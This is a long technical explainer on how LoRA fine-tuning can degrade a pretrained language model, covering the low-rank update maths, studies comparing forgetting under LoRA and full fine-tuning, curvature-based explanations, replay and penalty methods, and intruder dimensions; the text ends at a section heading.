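# When LoRA fine-tuning makes a pretrained model worse: documented cases, causes and tests

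## What LoRA changes in a model, and what counts as making it worse

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, customises a large neural network by training a small set of extra weights while the original weights stay fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced it for language models in *LoRA*, and it has become the most common way to adapt a model without retraining all of it. People use it to teach a general model a specialised skill, a house style or the vocabulary of a field. The customised model can sometimes be worse than the original, whether at the task it was trained for, at other tasks, or at refusing harmful requests.

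A language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, which adjusts its weights on huge amounts of text so that it gives a higher probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman, 2025) reports that today's leading models have upwards of a trillion weights and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a far smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. For a prompt x and an answer y, it raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each answer token given the prompt and the preceding answer tokens. The target task is the task on which the new data is meant to improve the model. The starting model is the model before this fine-tuning, whether it came straight from pretraining or had already learned to follow instructions.

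Full fine-tuning takes a lot of memory because every weight may change, so the training program has to hold a gradient and some running statistics for each weight as well as the weight itself. Using LoRA on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores one customisation from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions then take up about 354 gigabytes, including the original model, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Schulman adds that one server can keep many of these small add-ons, called adapters, in memory and answer requests for different versions in the same batch.

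### The low-rank update

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices. Each matrix W takes a vector x, a list of numbers that represents a token at that point in the network, and turns it into another vector, Wx. LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + γBA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. Training changes only A and B. The number r is the rank, and users set it far below d_out and d_in. The new output is Wx + γB(Ax), so A condenses the input to r numbers and B expands those r numbers into a correction to the old output. (The letters are not standard. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, use them the other way round.)

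A 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank r = 16, B and A each have 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so LoRA trains 131,072 in total, 0.78% as many as full fine-tuning of the matrix would. The count is proportional to the rank, so at r = 256 the share would be 12.5%.

Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the model's first outputs are exactly those of the starting model. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other. B changes first, and changes to A have little effect until B has grown. Schulman points out that this makes the effective learning rate rise during training even when the nominal rate is constant.

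The scaling factor γ is usually α/r, where the user picks α. BA is a sum of r matrices, one for each column of B and the matching row of A, so dividing by r turns the sum into an average. This keeps the early updates about the same size whatever the rank. Kalajdzievski (2023), in *A Rank Stabilization Scaling Factor for Fine-Tuning with LoRA*, argued that dividing by r shrinks the gradients too much at high rank, and that the divisor should be the square root of r. When Kalajdzievski trained Llama 2 on 20,000 instruction examples with ranks from 4 to 2048, all ranks reached about the same loss with the usual divisor, but higher ranks reached a lower loss with the square root.

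Rank alone is a poor guide to how far an adapter has moved a model, partly because people set α differently. Biderman and colleagues set α to twice the rank, so γ is always 2. Schulman kept α at 32 and could not improve on that. At rank 256, the first recipe gives γ = 2 and the second gives 0.125, a sixteenfold difference between two adapters that a model card might both describe as "rank 256". The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also matters. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) treats rank, multiplier, initialisation and learning rate as jointly determining the size of the update. In more than 3,000 experiments on LoRA and its variants, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found results more sensitive to the learning rate than to any other setting.

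Users also choose which matrices get an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, which control how the model combines information from different positions in the text. Biderman and colleagues got better results by also adapting the feed-forward matrices, as did Schulman. These matrices process each position separately and hold most of the weights.

### A matrix as a set of weighted directions

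Counting trained numbers gives a poor idea of how strongly an adapter acts. Singular value decomposition gives a better one. It rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term has an input direction v and an output direction u, called singular vectors, and a strength σ, called the singular value. Applying the term to an input multiplies the amount of the input that lies along v by σ and puts the result along u. The v's are at right angles to one another, as are the u's. The terms are ordered from strongest to weakest, and the singular vectors of the strongest terms are called the leading ones.

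A 2×2 matrix that multiplies the first coordinate of its input by 3 and the second by 1 has two directions, the axes, with strengths 3 and 1. Adding a rank-one update that multiplies the first coordinate by 0 and the second by 4 changes the strengths to 3 and 5. The update makes the weakest direction the strongest without changing any entry of the original matrix.

Real weight matrices spread their strength across many directions. In one attention matrix of Llama-2-7B, an open model Meta released in 2023, Biderman and colleagues needed roughly 2,000 of the 4,096 directions to account for 90% of the variance (in effect, of the sum of squared strengths). A LoRA update of rank 16 has at most 16 directions with any strength, but the rank doesn't limit how strong they are.

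Hu and colleagues compared the size of a LoRA update with that of the GPT-3 attention matrix it modified, measuring size as the square root of the sum of squared entries. The original matrix had a size of 61.95. A rank-4 update had a size of 6.91, about 11% as large, although the adapter contained less than 0.1% as many numbers as the matrix. Along the update's four directions, the original matrix had a size of only 0.32, so the update was about twenty times as large there. Four random directions would have given 0.02, which suggests that training had amplified something already faintly present in GPT-3. At rank 64, the update was only about twice as large as the original matrix along the update's directions.

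That result comes from one matrix in one old model, and the target task may require amplifying a faint direction. It does show that an adapter can be small by one measure and large by another. Some updates go further and add intruder dimensions, which are leading directions unlike any in the original matrix. These are discussed later, with updates that are too strong.

### Why frozen weights do not preserve behaviour

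LoRA leaves the stored weights W unchanged, but this doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its original abilities, because the fine-tuned layer uses W + γBA. The correction γBAx applies to every input x that passes through the layer, including inputs unrelated to the target task. It is zero only if x has no component along any of the directions A responds to, or if B maps Ax to zero, and either is unlikely for an ordinary input.

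Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to protect abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't use, because the training loss covers only the examples in that data. If those are all insurance claims, a LoRA correction that also damages the model's arithmetic doesn't increase the loss unless the claims involve arithmetic. The corrections also compound, because every layer after the first receives inputs that earlier corrections have already shifted. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with seven adaptable matrices in each, so an adapter on all of them changes 224 matrices.

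Because LoRA freezes the original weights, switching off the adapter restores the starting model exactly, as long as the adapter is a separate file. Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning*, part of the manual for the company's model software, gives a single command for this. Recovery is harder after the adapter is merged, which means computing W + γBA once and storing the result in place of W. Merging is popular because it removes the extra computation at each request. Hu and colleagues note that subtracting the update recovers W, but this requires that someone kept the update. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the manual page for the company's adapter library, distinguishes a merge that can be undone from one that does not keep the adapter in memory. Someone who has only the merged file from the second kind, and no copy of the original, cannot get the starting model back.

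Disabling an unmerged LoRA adapter normally restores the original model, but it also removes whatever the model gained from the adapter. This doesn't help a company that needs both the new skill and the old abilities in the same answer. A few LoRA variants, including OLoRA and LoRA-GA, change the original weights before training begins to give the adapter a better starting point. With these variants, disabling the adapter does not by itself restore the original model, even before merging.

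Other methods also train few weights. Bottleneck adapters are small two-layer networks inserted between a model's existing layers. They cannot be merged into the original matrices, so they add a processing step. In tests by Hu and colleagues on GPT-2 medium, they slowed short single requests by 20 to 30%. Prompt tuning keeps the layers unchanged and trains a few artificial token vectors that go before the user's text and take up some of the model's input space. Both methods can change behaviour on inputs outside the target task, for the same general reason as LoRA. But most of the evidence about damage concerns LoRA, and its numbers do not apply to methods that change other parts of the network. From here on, "adapter" means a LoRA adapter unless another kind is named.

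### Worse than what?

Claims that LoRA "hurts performance" mix up three comparisons. One sets the fine-tuned model against the starting model on the target task. Another sets it against the starting model on everything else, which includes general knowledge, other languages, programming and safety behaviour. The remaining one sets LoRA against full fine-tuning on the same data. Here is an invented example, with scores in percent correct, for a model that a firm has trained to sort insurance claims:

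| Model | Sorting claims (target task) | General questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 70 |
| Adapter X | 75 | 62 |
| Adapter Y | 57 | 70 |
| Full fine-tuning | 80 | 55 |

Compared with the pretrained model, adapter X gained 15 points on claims and lost 8 on general questions. Compared with full fine-tuning, it scored 5 points lower on claims and 7 points higher on general questions. Whether X counts as better or worse therefore depends on both the task and the model it is compared with. Adapter Y lost no points on general questions, but the training failed to improve it on claims, which was its only purpose.

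Only the comparisons with the starting model can show that a model got worse. At sorting claims, X improved by 5 points less than the fully fine-tuned model, but both do better than the model the firm began with. A comparison with full fine-tuning can also hide a loss. A report that "LoRA forgets less" would be accurate, since X lost less general ability than the fully fine-tuned model, but X still lost 8 points.

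Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a broad mixture of instructions and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model solved 14.5% of the problems before training. After two passes through the data, it solved 25.1% with a rank-16 LoRA adapter and 32.4% with full fine-tuning. LoRA therefore improved the model on this test, but by less than full fine-tuning did.

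In early tests of LoRA, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries. It scored 74.0% with LoRA and 73.8% with full fine-tuning, a difference within the noise. LoRA also did at least as well on the other two tasks they gave GPT-3. These results suggest that LoRA can learn such tasks as well as full fine-tuning, but they cover only the tasks GPT-3 was fine-tuned on and don't show what happened to its other abilities.

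Forgetting and negative transfer are measured against different baselines. Forgetting is the loss of performance on something the starting model could do, like X's 8 points. Negative transfer occurs when training on one task or domain makes performance on another lower than it would be without that training. Suppose a starting model scores 50 on summarising contracts. An adapter trained on contracts alone scores 76, and an adapter trained on contracts and poetry together scores 70. Adding poetry lowered the score by 6 points, which is negative transfer, but there is no forgetting because 70 is well above 50. Comparing the second adapter only with the starting model would miss the negative transfer.

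An average score can also hide losses. A model that scores 70 before and after training may have lost some correct answers and gained as many others, so testing an adapter properly means tracking individual answers. "Everything else" is also open-ended. Y's unchanged score covers only one set of general questions, and its refusals or its French may still have got worse.

Comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning can still help identify why a model got worse. If full fine-tuning does the same damage on the same data, the low-rank form of the update is probably not the cause, and the data or the length of training is a more likely one. The comparison only works if both methods have suitable settings. Schulman found that LoRA's best learning rate was consistently about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so using the same rate for both handicaps at least one of them. In Schulman's experiments, LoRA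 learned as well as full fine-tuning when the rates were tuned separately, all layers had adapters, and the dataset was within the adapter's capacity.

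## Llama-2 trained on code and mathematics: does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

The best-known evidence that LoRA protects a model's existing abilities comes from Biderman and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA preserved far more of those abilities than full fine-tuning after training on code, but had little or no advantage after training on mathematics. Part of the difference seems to come from the choice of learning rate, because full fine-tuning forgets much less at a low rate.

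### The original comparison

Biderman and colleagues used two kinds of training data for each subject, raw text and questions with worked answers. The raw text was 20 billion tokens of Python code and 14.7 billion tokens of web pages containing mathematics. The programming questions came from Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K, a set of exercises that GPT-4 had made progressively harder. The mathematics questions came from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 problems that GPT-3.5 produced by rewording and extending the training questions of GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark.

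"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" compares full fine-tuning on each dataset with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with adapters on every attention and feed-forward matrix. Training ran for 0.25 to 20 billion tokens on the raw text, and for 1 to 16 passes through the questions. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each method before the main runs.

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measures learning with HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics. HumanEval has 164 problems, each asking for a short Python function, and an answer counts as correct only if it passes automatic tests. To measure forgetting, the paper averages a model's accuracy on three multiple-choice tests, and a fall in this average indicates forgetting. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, WinoGrande asks what a pronoun refers to, and ARC-Challenge asks grade-school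 science questions.

Apart from the 14.5% on GSM8K, Llama-2-7B's starting scores appear only as lines on charts. The most lightly trained adapters solved about 14% of HumanEval and had general scores of 64 to 65%, so the starting model probably scored about the same. Random guessing would give a general score of about 33%, because HellaSwag and ARC questions usually have four options and WinoGrande questions have two.

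The table compares LoRA at rank 256 with full fine-tuning after equal amounts of training. All scores are percentages. The target test is HumanEval for the two programming rows and GSM8K for the two mathematics rows.

| Training data | LoRA, target test | LoRA, general score | Full, target test | Full, general score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 | 26.3 | 54.5 |
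| Programming questions, 4 passes | 49.8 | 63.1 | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Mathematics web pages, 20 billion tokens | 20.2 | 61.6 | 29.3 | 61.8 |
| Mathematics questions, 4 passes | 62.5 | 59.9 | 64.2 | 59.0 |

LoRA's advantage is clearest on the programming questions. After four passes through the training data, the rank-256 adapter scored higher than full fine-tuning on both HumanEval and general ability. Full fine-tuning needed eight passes to match the adapter's HumanEval score of 49.7%, and by then its general score had dropped to 44.6%, compared with 63.1% for the adapter. Lower-rank adapters preserved as much or slightly more general ability after four passes, but they solved only 35.8% of HumanEval at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

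LoRA still forgot a lot when training ran long enough. After 16 passes through the programming questions, the general score was 50.9% with LoRA at rank 64 and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. If the starting model scored 65%, it lost a little under half of its advantage over guessing with LoRA, and about three-quarters with full fine-tuning.

With raw Python code, LoRA forgot less but also learned less, so the final scores don't show which method forgets less for the same amount of learning. Comparing models with similar programming scores is more informative. Full fine-tuning reached 21.8% on HumanEval after 4 billion tokens, with a general score of 59.9%. The rank-256 LoRA adapter reached 22.4% with a general score of 61.7%, about two points higher, but took all 20 billion tokens, five times as much data.

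LoRA did not have this advantage in mathematics. After training on the web pages, both methods had general scores near 62%, but full fine-tuning scored nine percentage points higher on GSM8K. After two passes through the mathematics questions, full fine-tuning solved 64.1% of GSM8K and had a general score of 59.9%. The rank-256 LoRA adapter had the same general score after four passes but solved only 62.5%. After 16 passes, the general scores were 56.7% for LoRA and 55.9% for full fine-tuning.

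Biderman and colleagues concluded that LoRA seemed to offer a better trade-off between learning and forgetting for code, while full fine-tuning seemed to offer a better one for mathematics. They found it hard to say whether the two methods differ fundamentally. The title of their paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, does not reflect the difference between the code and mathematics results.

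### What could explain the difference

"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" proposes that LoRA forgets less because it keeps the model close to where it started. Several observations fit this explanation. When the models generated 50 solutions to each HumanEval problem, full fine-tuning produced fewer distinct answers than the starting model did, and LoRA fell in between. This is a crude measure, because any difference in the text counted as a distinct answer. Two older ways to restrain training are weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training. On the programming questions, models trained with either one forgot about as much as with plain full fine-tuning.

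"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" also examines how full fine-tuning on raw Python code changes the weights. Capturing 90% of the variance in that change took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has, which could explain why LoRA learned less from the code. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't prove a good low-rank solution is impossible, because full fine-tuning may use many directions that the task doesn't need.

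The difference between code and mathematics may come from the training data. The mathematics web pages contain a lot of ordinary English, so they are more similar to Llama-2's pretraining data than Python code is, and all the models forgot least when trained on them.

Rank and subject don't fully explain the forgetting. After 16 passes through the programming questions, the adapter at rank 256 had a slightly higher general score than the one at rank 64, so forgetting didn't simply increase with rank. But Biderman and colleagues had also halved the learning rate for rank 256, because training became unstable at the higher learning rate. Learning rate also complicates the comparison between subjects. In preliminary two-pass runs, the best learning rate for full fine-tuning was five times as high on programming questions (0.00005), where it forgot most, as on mathematics questions (0.00001).

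The ranking of the two methods can change with the length of training. On the broad mixture of instructions described earlier, full fine-tuning had the best general score after two passes, at 66.0% compared with 64.9 to 65.3% for LoRA. After six passes it had the worst, at 62.1%, while the rank-16 adapter scored 65.7%.

### One learning rate or several

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, repeated the mathematics comparison on Llama-2-7B. They used four learning rates for full fine-tuning, from 0.00001 to 0.0001, and four for LoRA, from 0.00005 to 0.0005, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They tested each model at regular intervals during one pass through MetaMathQA, so each method produced many checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with different balances of learning and forgetting.

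They compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers. One checkpoint dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of checkpoints that no other checkpoint dominates. Moving along it means giving up some of one ability to get more of the other. Here is an invented example with two learning rates per method:

| Method and learning rate | Mathematics | General score |
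|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, high | 64 | 56 |
| Full fine-tuning, low | 62 | 62 |
| LoRA, high | 61 | 60 |
| LoRA, low | 57 | 61 |

Full fine-tuning at the low learning rate beats both LoRA models on both mathematics and general questions, and the frontier consists of the two fully fine-tuned models. A researcher who keeps only the rate with the best mathematics score for each method will miss this. They will compare the two high-rate models, find LoRA 3 points worse at mathematics and 4 points better on general questions, and conclude that it "learns less and forgets less".

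Liu and colleagues similarly found that for every LoRA checkpoint, there was a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. When they kept only the learning rate that was best for mathematics, they again saw the older pattern, in which LoRA learned less and forgot less. At smaller learning rates, full fine-tuning tended to learn more and forget less than LoRA. Rank 64 also forgot more than rank 256 when each used its best learning rate. They explained that training at rank 256 failed at the highest learning rate, so its best rate was lower.

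Liu and colleagues' evidence is narrower than the headline result might suggest. At the 7-billion-parameter scale, they trained a 2023 model for one pass over one mathematics dataset, and Biderman and colleagues had already found a better trade-off for full fine-tuning in mathematics. Liu and colleagues' other LoRA comparison used GPT-2-small, a model with about 123 million parameters that they pretrained themselves. The LoRA settings they list for it are also for mathematics. They trained GPT-2 on programming questions too, but to compare optimizers.

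In the programming experiments, LoRA kept a general score 18 points higher than full fine-tuning did at the same HumanEval score. That result holds for the settings tested, but full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate might close much of the gap. The mathematics experiments make this plausible, but they can't show how much of the gap would remain.

A frontier also shows the best trade-offs found by a search, which a single run may not match. Finding the better fully fine-tuned model takes several runs, tests of the old abilities, and enough memory to train every weight. Someone who only has enough memory for LoRA can still search for a better trade-off by comparing several learning rates. In the GPT-2 experiments, higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better trade-off, so a low rank is not a reliable way to prevent forgetting.

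Using the same learning rate for both methods creates the opposite problem. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then trained it on mathematics. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and also forgot more. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, which was probably too low for LoRA, given the tenfold difference in best rates that Schulman found. The result shows that a method can learn little and still forget a lot, but it is weak evidence about how the two methods compare when each is well tuned.

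### Forgetting as curvature

A short derivation helps to explain why the learning rate matters so much. Write all the weights of the pretrained model as one long list, θ₀, and the change made by fine-tuning as Δθ. Let L be the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its original kind of text. For a small change, a Taylor expansion gives

L(θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀΔθ + ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss at θ₀. H is the Hessian, or curvature matrix, which records how the slope changes as the weights move. Pretraining pushes the loss down until the model is near a minimum, where the ground is level and g is close to zero. That leaves

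forgetting ≈ L(θ₀ + Δθ) − L(θ₀) ≈ ½ΔθᵀHΔθ

The matrix H has its own set of directions at right angles to one another, each with a curvature h. If the update moves a distance c₁ along one of them, c₂ along another, and so on, the formula becomes

forgetting ≈ ½(h₁c₁² + h₂c₂² + …)

This predicts that doubling an update without changing its direction makes forgetting four times as large, and that two updates of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Suppose the curvature is 100 in a steep direction and 1 in a flat one. Moving 0.1 in the steep direction raises the pretraining loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while moving 0.1 in the flat direction raises it by only 0.005. An update would have to go ten times as far in the flat direction to do the same damage.

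For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 49 billion billion entries, far too many to compute. Liu and colleagues therefore simplify it one layer at a time. For a layer that turns an input x into y = Wx, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to y. They replace the curvature with the average of this gradient multiplied by itself, a standard substitute called the Fisher information matrix. They then treat δ and x as independent and keep only the part that depends on x. If ΔW is the change to the layer's weights, this gives

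forgetting in the layer ∝ ½ E‖ΔWx‖²

E is the average over pretraining text, and the double bars mean the length of the vector. For LoRA, the right-hand side is half the average squared length of the adapter's correction, γBAx, on that text.

This formula doesn't include the rank or whether W is frozen. A rank-16 adapter that responds strongly to directions common in ordinary text can do more damage than a full update that makes small changes everywhere.

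Liu and colleagues use the same formula to argue that full fine-tuning should work best with the optimizer used in pretraining. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes; AdamW is the usual one, and Muon is a newer alternative. They pretrained and fine-tuned GPT-2 with every combination of the two, and using the same optimizer in both stages always gave the better trade-off. They attribute this to AdamW producing models whose layers receive sparse inputs, with a few large numbers and many small ones. AdamW's updates suit such inputs because they spread the change over many weights, so the total effect on any one input is small. They argue that LoRA's update, the product BA, generally can't take the ideal form. Their proof relies on strong simplifying assumptions about the inputs, so the measured trade-offs are better evidence than the theory.

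A mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers probably doesn't explain the older results. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned with Lion, which Liu and colleagues place in the same family as AdamW, the optimizer used to pretrain Llama-2.

The approximation assumes a small update, an assumption that may not hold after 16 passes through a dataset. It also assumes that the starting model is near a minimum of the pretraining loss, but an instruction-tuned model may have moved away from that minimum. The approximation applies only to how well the model predicts pretraining text, and a test score can fall for other reasons.

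### Testing the account with lower learning rates

If this account is right, a training method should cause less forgetting when it reaches the same performance with a smaller or better-directed change. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) tested the effect of the learning rate on four models of about a billion parameters each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They used a range of learning rates to train each model on conversations with an assistant, then compared versions that had reached the same training loss. The versions trained at higher rates did worse on six general tests, and their internal representations of text had drifted further from those of the starting model.

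Large steps cause more drift than small ones for the same reduction in training loss. Rofin and colleagues found that the drift from one step grew in proportion to its size, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Suppose a step of size 1 lowers the loss by 0.10 and a step of size 2 lowers it by 0.16. Lowering the loss by 0.80 then takes eight small steps, with a total drift of 8, or five large steps, with a total drift of 10.

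The curvature formula also predicts that the same fine-tuning should do more damage to a model with higher curvature. To test this, Rofin and colleagues took versions of a model from different stages of pretraining and fine-tuned each for the same number of steps. They couldn't compute the curvature of large models directly, so they estimated it by adding random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, this estimate stayed flat for most of pretraining and then rose sharply when the developers began to reduce the learning rate. Forgetting at high fine-tuning learning rates jumped at the same point. This fits the formula well, although Rofin and colleagues point out that the evidence for a causal link is partly correlational.

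Their main experiments do not include LoRA. The evidence for LoRA comes from Liu and colleagues' learning-rate sweeps on Llama-2-7B. Higher rates generally gave better mathematics scores but much more forgetting. A lower rate is therefore worth trying with an adapter, but it can slow training. In models with 6 million parameters, Marek and colleagues found that once the rate was low, halving it again doubled the number of steps needed to reach the same loss and brought no further benefit. Rofin and colleagues compared models by training loss, not by performance on new examples of the target task, so their results can't identify the best rate for a user who wants both good performance on that task and little forgetting.

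### Replaying earlier data

Replay means continuing to train on the old kind of data alongside the new. Marek and colleagues minimise a combined loss:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × loss on old data

The user chooses λ, which sets how much the old data counts. For the old-data loss, they tried both the ordinary next-token loss and a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the starting model's. For small updates, the KL divergence is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which replaces H above. The penalty therefore limits nearly the same quantity as the curvature formula, without computing a curvature matrix.

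Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, so Marek and colleagues had the starting model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, generate a substitute. Given only the marker that opens a text, it produced passages that looked like pretraining data, such as medical abstracts, notes on fairy tales and Python programs. They then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary fine-tuning improved its Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. The KL penalty prevented almost all of that loss, whether the replay text came from the model itself or from the public pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3.

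Next-token training on the OLMo 3 data instead made forgetting worse than with no replay, probably because it pushed the model to learn a second new kind of text. The KL penalty only penalizes changes in the model's predictions on that text. The advice to mix in general data is therefore incomplete, at least when that data comes from a different source than the model's own pretraining data.

Replay also failed when the model had no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on about 17,000 tokens per parameter, and further training could not improve its Spanish without making its English worse, whatever value of λ they used. Large models have more spare capacity, but most of the experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and only the Verilog test used one with a billion. They compared replay with LoRA but did not combine the two.

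Replay can help with the target task too. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, trained 150-million-parameter models with only 4 million tokens of target data. Mixing in general web text lowered the loss on new examples from the target domain. Without replay, the model would have needed between 1.09 and 1.87 times as much target data to do as well, with the smallest benefit for code and the largest for instruction following. When they fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, replay improved accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and at answering questions in Basque by up to 2%.

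They suggest that replay makes the first steps of fine-tuning more stable and the model less likely to overfit a small dataset. If so, some of the apparent trade-off between old and new abilities comes from poor training and is avoidable. But they measured only the target task, so their results don't show how much forgetting replay prevented. Their main experiments also don't use LoRA. Replay makes training longer, since a run that spends a fifth of its steps on old data needs 25% more steps to cover the same target data.

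### Penalising changes in steep directions

Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested the prediction about direction on LoRA itself. Their method, LaLoRA, adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss:

penalty = λ × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Each wᵢ is one of the numbers in A or B, and wᵢ⁰ is its value before training. Fᵢ is an estimate of curvature, computed by squaring the gradient for that weight on a small sample of old-task data. The larger Fᵢ is, the larger the penalty for changing that weight. A penalty with the same Fᵢ for every weight is a good comparison because it limits the size of the update regardless of its direction.

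They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K with rank-16 adapters and measured forgetting with the same three multiple-choice tests as Biderman and colleagues. They tuned λ for each penalty once to favour old abilities and once to favour the new task. The scores are percentages averaged over three runs.

| Method | General score | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA without a penalty | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| Plain penalty, favouring old abilities | 65.7 | 18.4 |
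| LaLoRA, favouring old abilities | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| Plain penalty, favouring the new task | 63.3 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, favouring the new task | 63.5 | 25.3 |

With the settings that favour old abilities, both penalties recovered at least four points of general ability, but the plain penalty lowered the GSM8K score by 6.4 points and LaLoRA lowered it by only 0.8. This fits the formula, since the model could learn the task by moving mostly in flat directions. Sliwa and colleagues confirmed that LaLoRA strongly suppressed changes to the 10% of adapter weights with the highest estimated curvature, while ordinary LoRA changed all groups of weights more evenly.

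With the settings that favour the new task, the two penalties did about equally well, differing by less than the variation between runs. A user who wants only moderate protection may therefore get most of the benefit from the plain penalty, which needs no old data. More detailed estimates of curvature, which account for interactions between weights, did not improve LaLoRA.

The main weakness of the test is that Sliwa and colleagues estimated curvature on data from the same three benchmarks they used to measure forgetting, so LaLoRA was given information about the abilities it was tested on. They partly addressed this by estimating curvature from one benchmark at a time. Using only WinoGrande or only ARC-Challenge still reduced forgetting on all three, though by less than using all of them. But all three benchmarks are short multiple-choice tests in English, so it is unclear whether the protection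 would extend to very different abilities, such as programming or refusing harmful requests.

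## Updates that are too strong: how an adapter can overwrite a layer's main directions

An adapter can damage a model by giving a weight matrix a new direction stronger than most of those it acquired in pretraining. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) named these intruder dimensions in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They found many in models trained with LoRA and almost none after full fine-tuning, and shrinking the intruder dimensions undid part of the forgetting. A formula from 2026 estimates how strong an update must be before an intruder dimension appears. Intruder dimensions can't be the only cause of forgetting, because models also forget without them.

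### Finding intruder dimensions

The search for intruders compares a matrix's singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Ignoring the sign, a singular vector y of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if

maxᵢ |cos(y, xᵢ)| < ε

Here xᵢ are the singular vectors of the original matrix, and ε is a cutoff the researcher chooses, often 0.5. So an intruder doesn't closely resemble any single one of those vectors.

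A new direction can have low similarity to every original direction, even though the original directions together span the whole space. In n dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all the axes has a similarity of 1/√n with each of them. This is 0.71 in two dimensions, but only 0.016 when n is 4,096.

To count the intruders in a model, Shuttleworth and colleagues do the following for every matrix:

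1. Compute the singular value decompositions of W and W + γBA.
2. Take the output singular vectors of the fine-tuned matrix with the largest singular values, usually the top ten.
3. Compare each one with every output singular vector of the original matrix, and keep the highest similarity.
4. Count the vector as an intruder if that similarity is below ε.

The total over all matrices is the model's intruder count. This takes only the two sets of weights and no test data.

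The researchers counted intruders in RoBERTa-base, a small 2019 model that predicts missing words, after training it on six classification tasks. They also examined the Llama-2-7B models that Biderman and colleagues had trained on code and mathematics. The LoRA versions of Llama-2-7B had intruders among their ten leading directions at ranks up to 256, while the fully fine-tuned models almost never did. The contrast was weaker when the researchers looked beyond the leading directions, and in the models trained on programming questions, LoRA and full fine-tuning then had similar numbers of intruders.

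As training continues, intruders' singular values grow and they move up the ranking. At rank 8, training on more data produced more intruders. LoRA may create them partly because it multiplies two trained matrices. If A and B both have strengths of 3 and 1 along matching directions, their product has strengths of 9 and 1, so it is more lopsided than either. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with equal strengths in all its directions and trained only B, far fewer intruders appeared.

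Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, object to using cosine similarity this way. Reordering a layer's hidden units, and the next layer's weights to match, changes the similarities but leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a low similarity doesn't prove that the model has lost an ability. However, fine-tuning is unlikely to reorder units like this, so reordering is unlikely to explain the intruders.

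Wang and colleagues instead count a direction as an intruder only if very little of it lies in the space spanned by the original leading directions. The two definitions can give different results. For example, an equal mixture of five original leading directions has a similarity of 0.45 with each, so it is an intruder under the earlier definition when ε is 0.5. It is not an intruder under Wang and colleagues' definition, because it lies entirely within the original space.

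### When LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning

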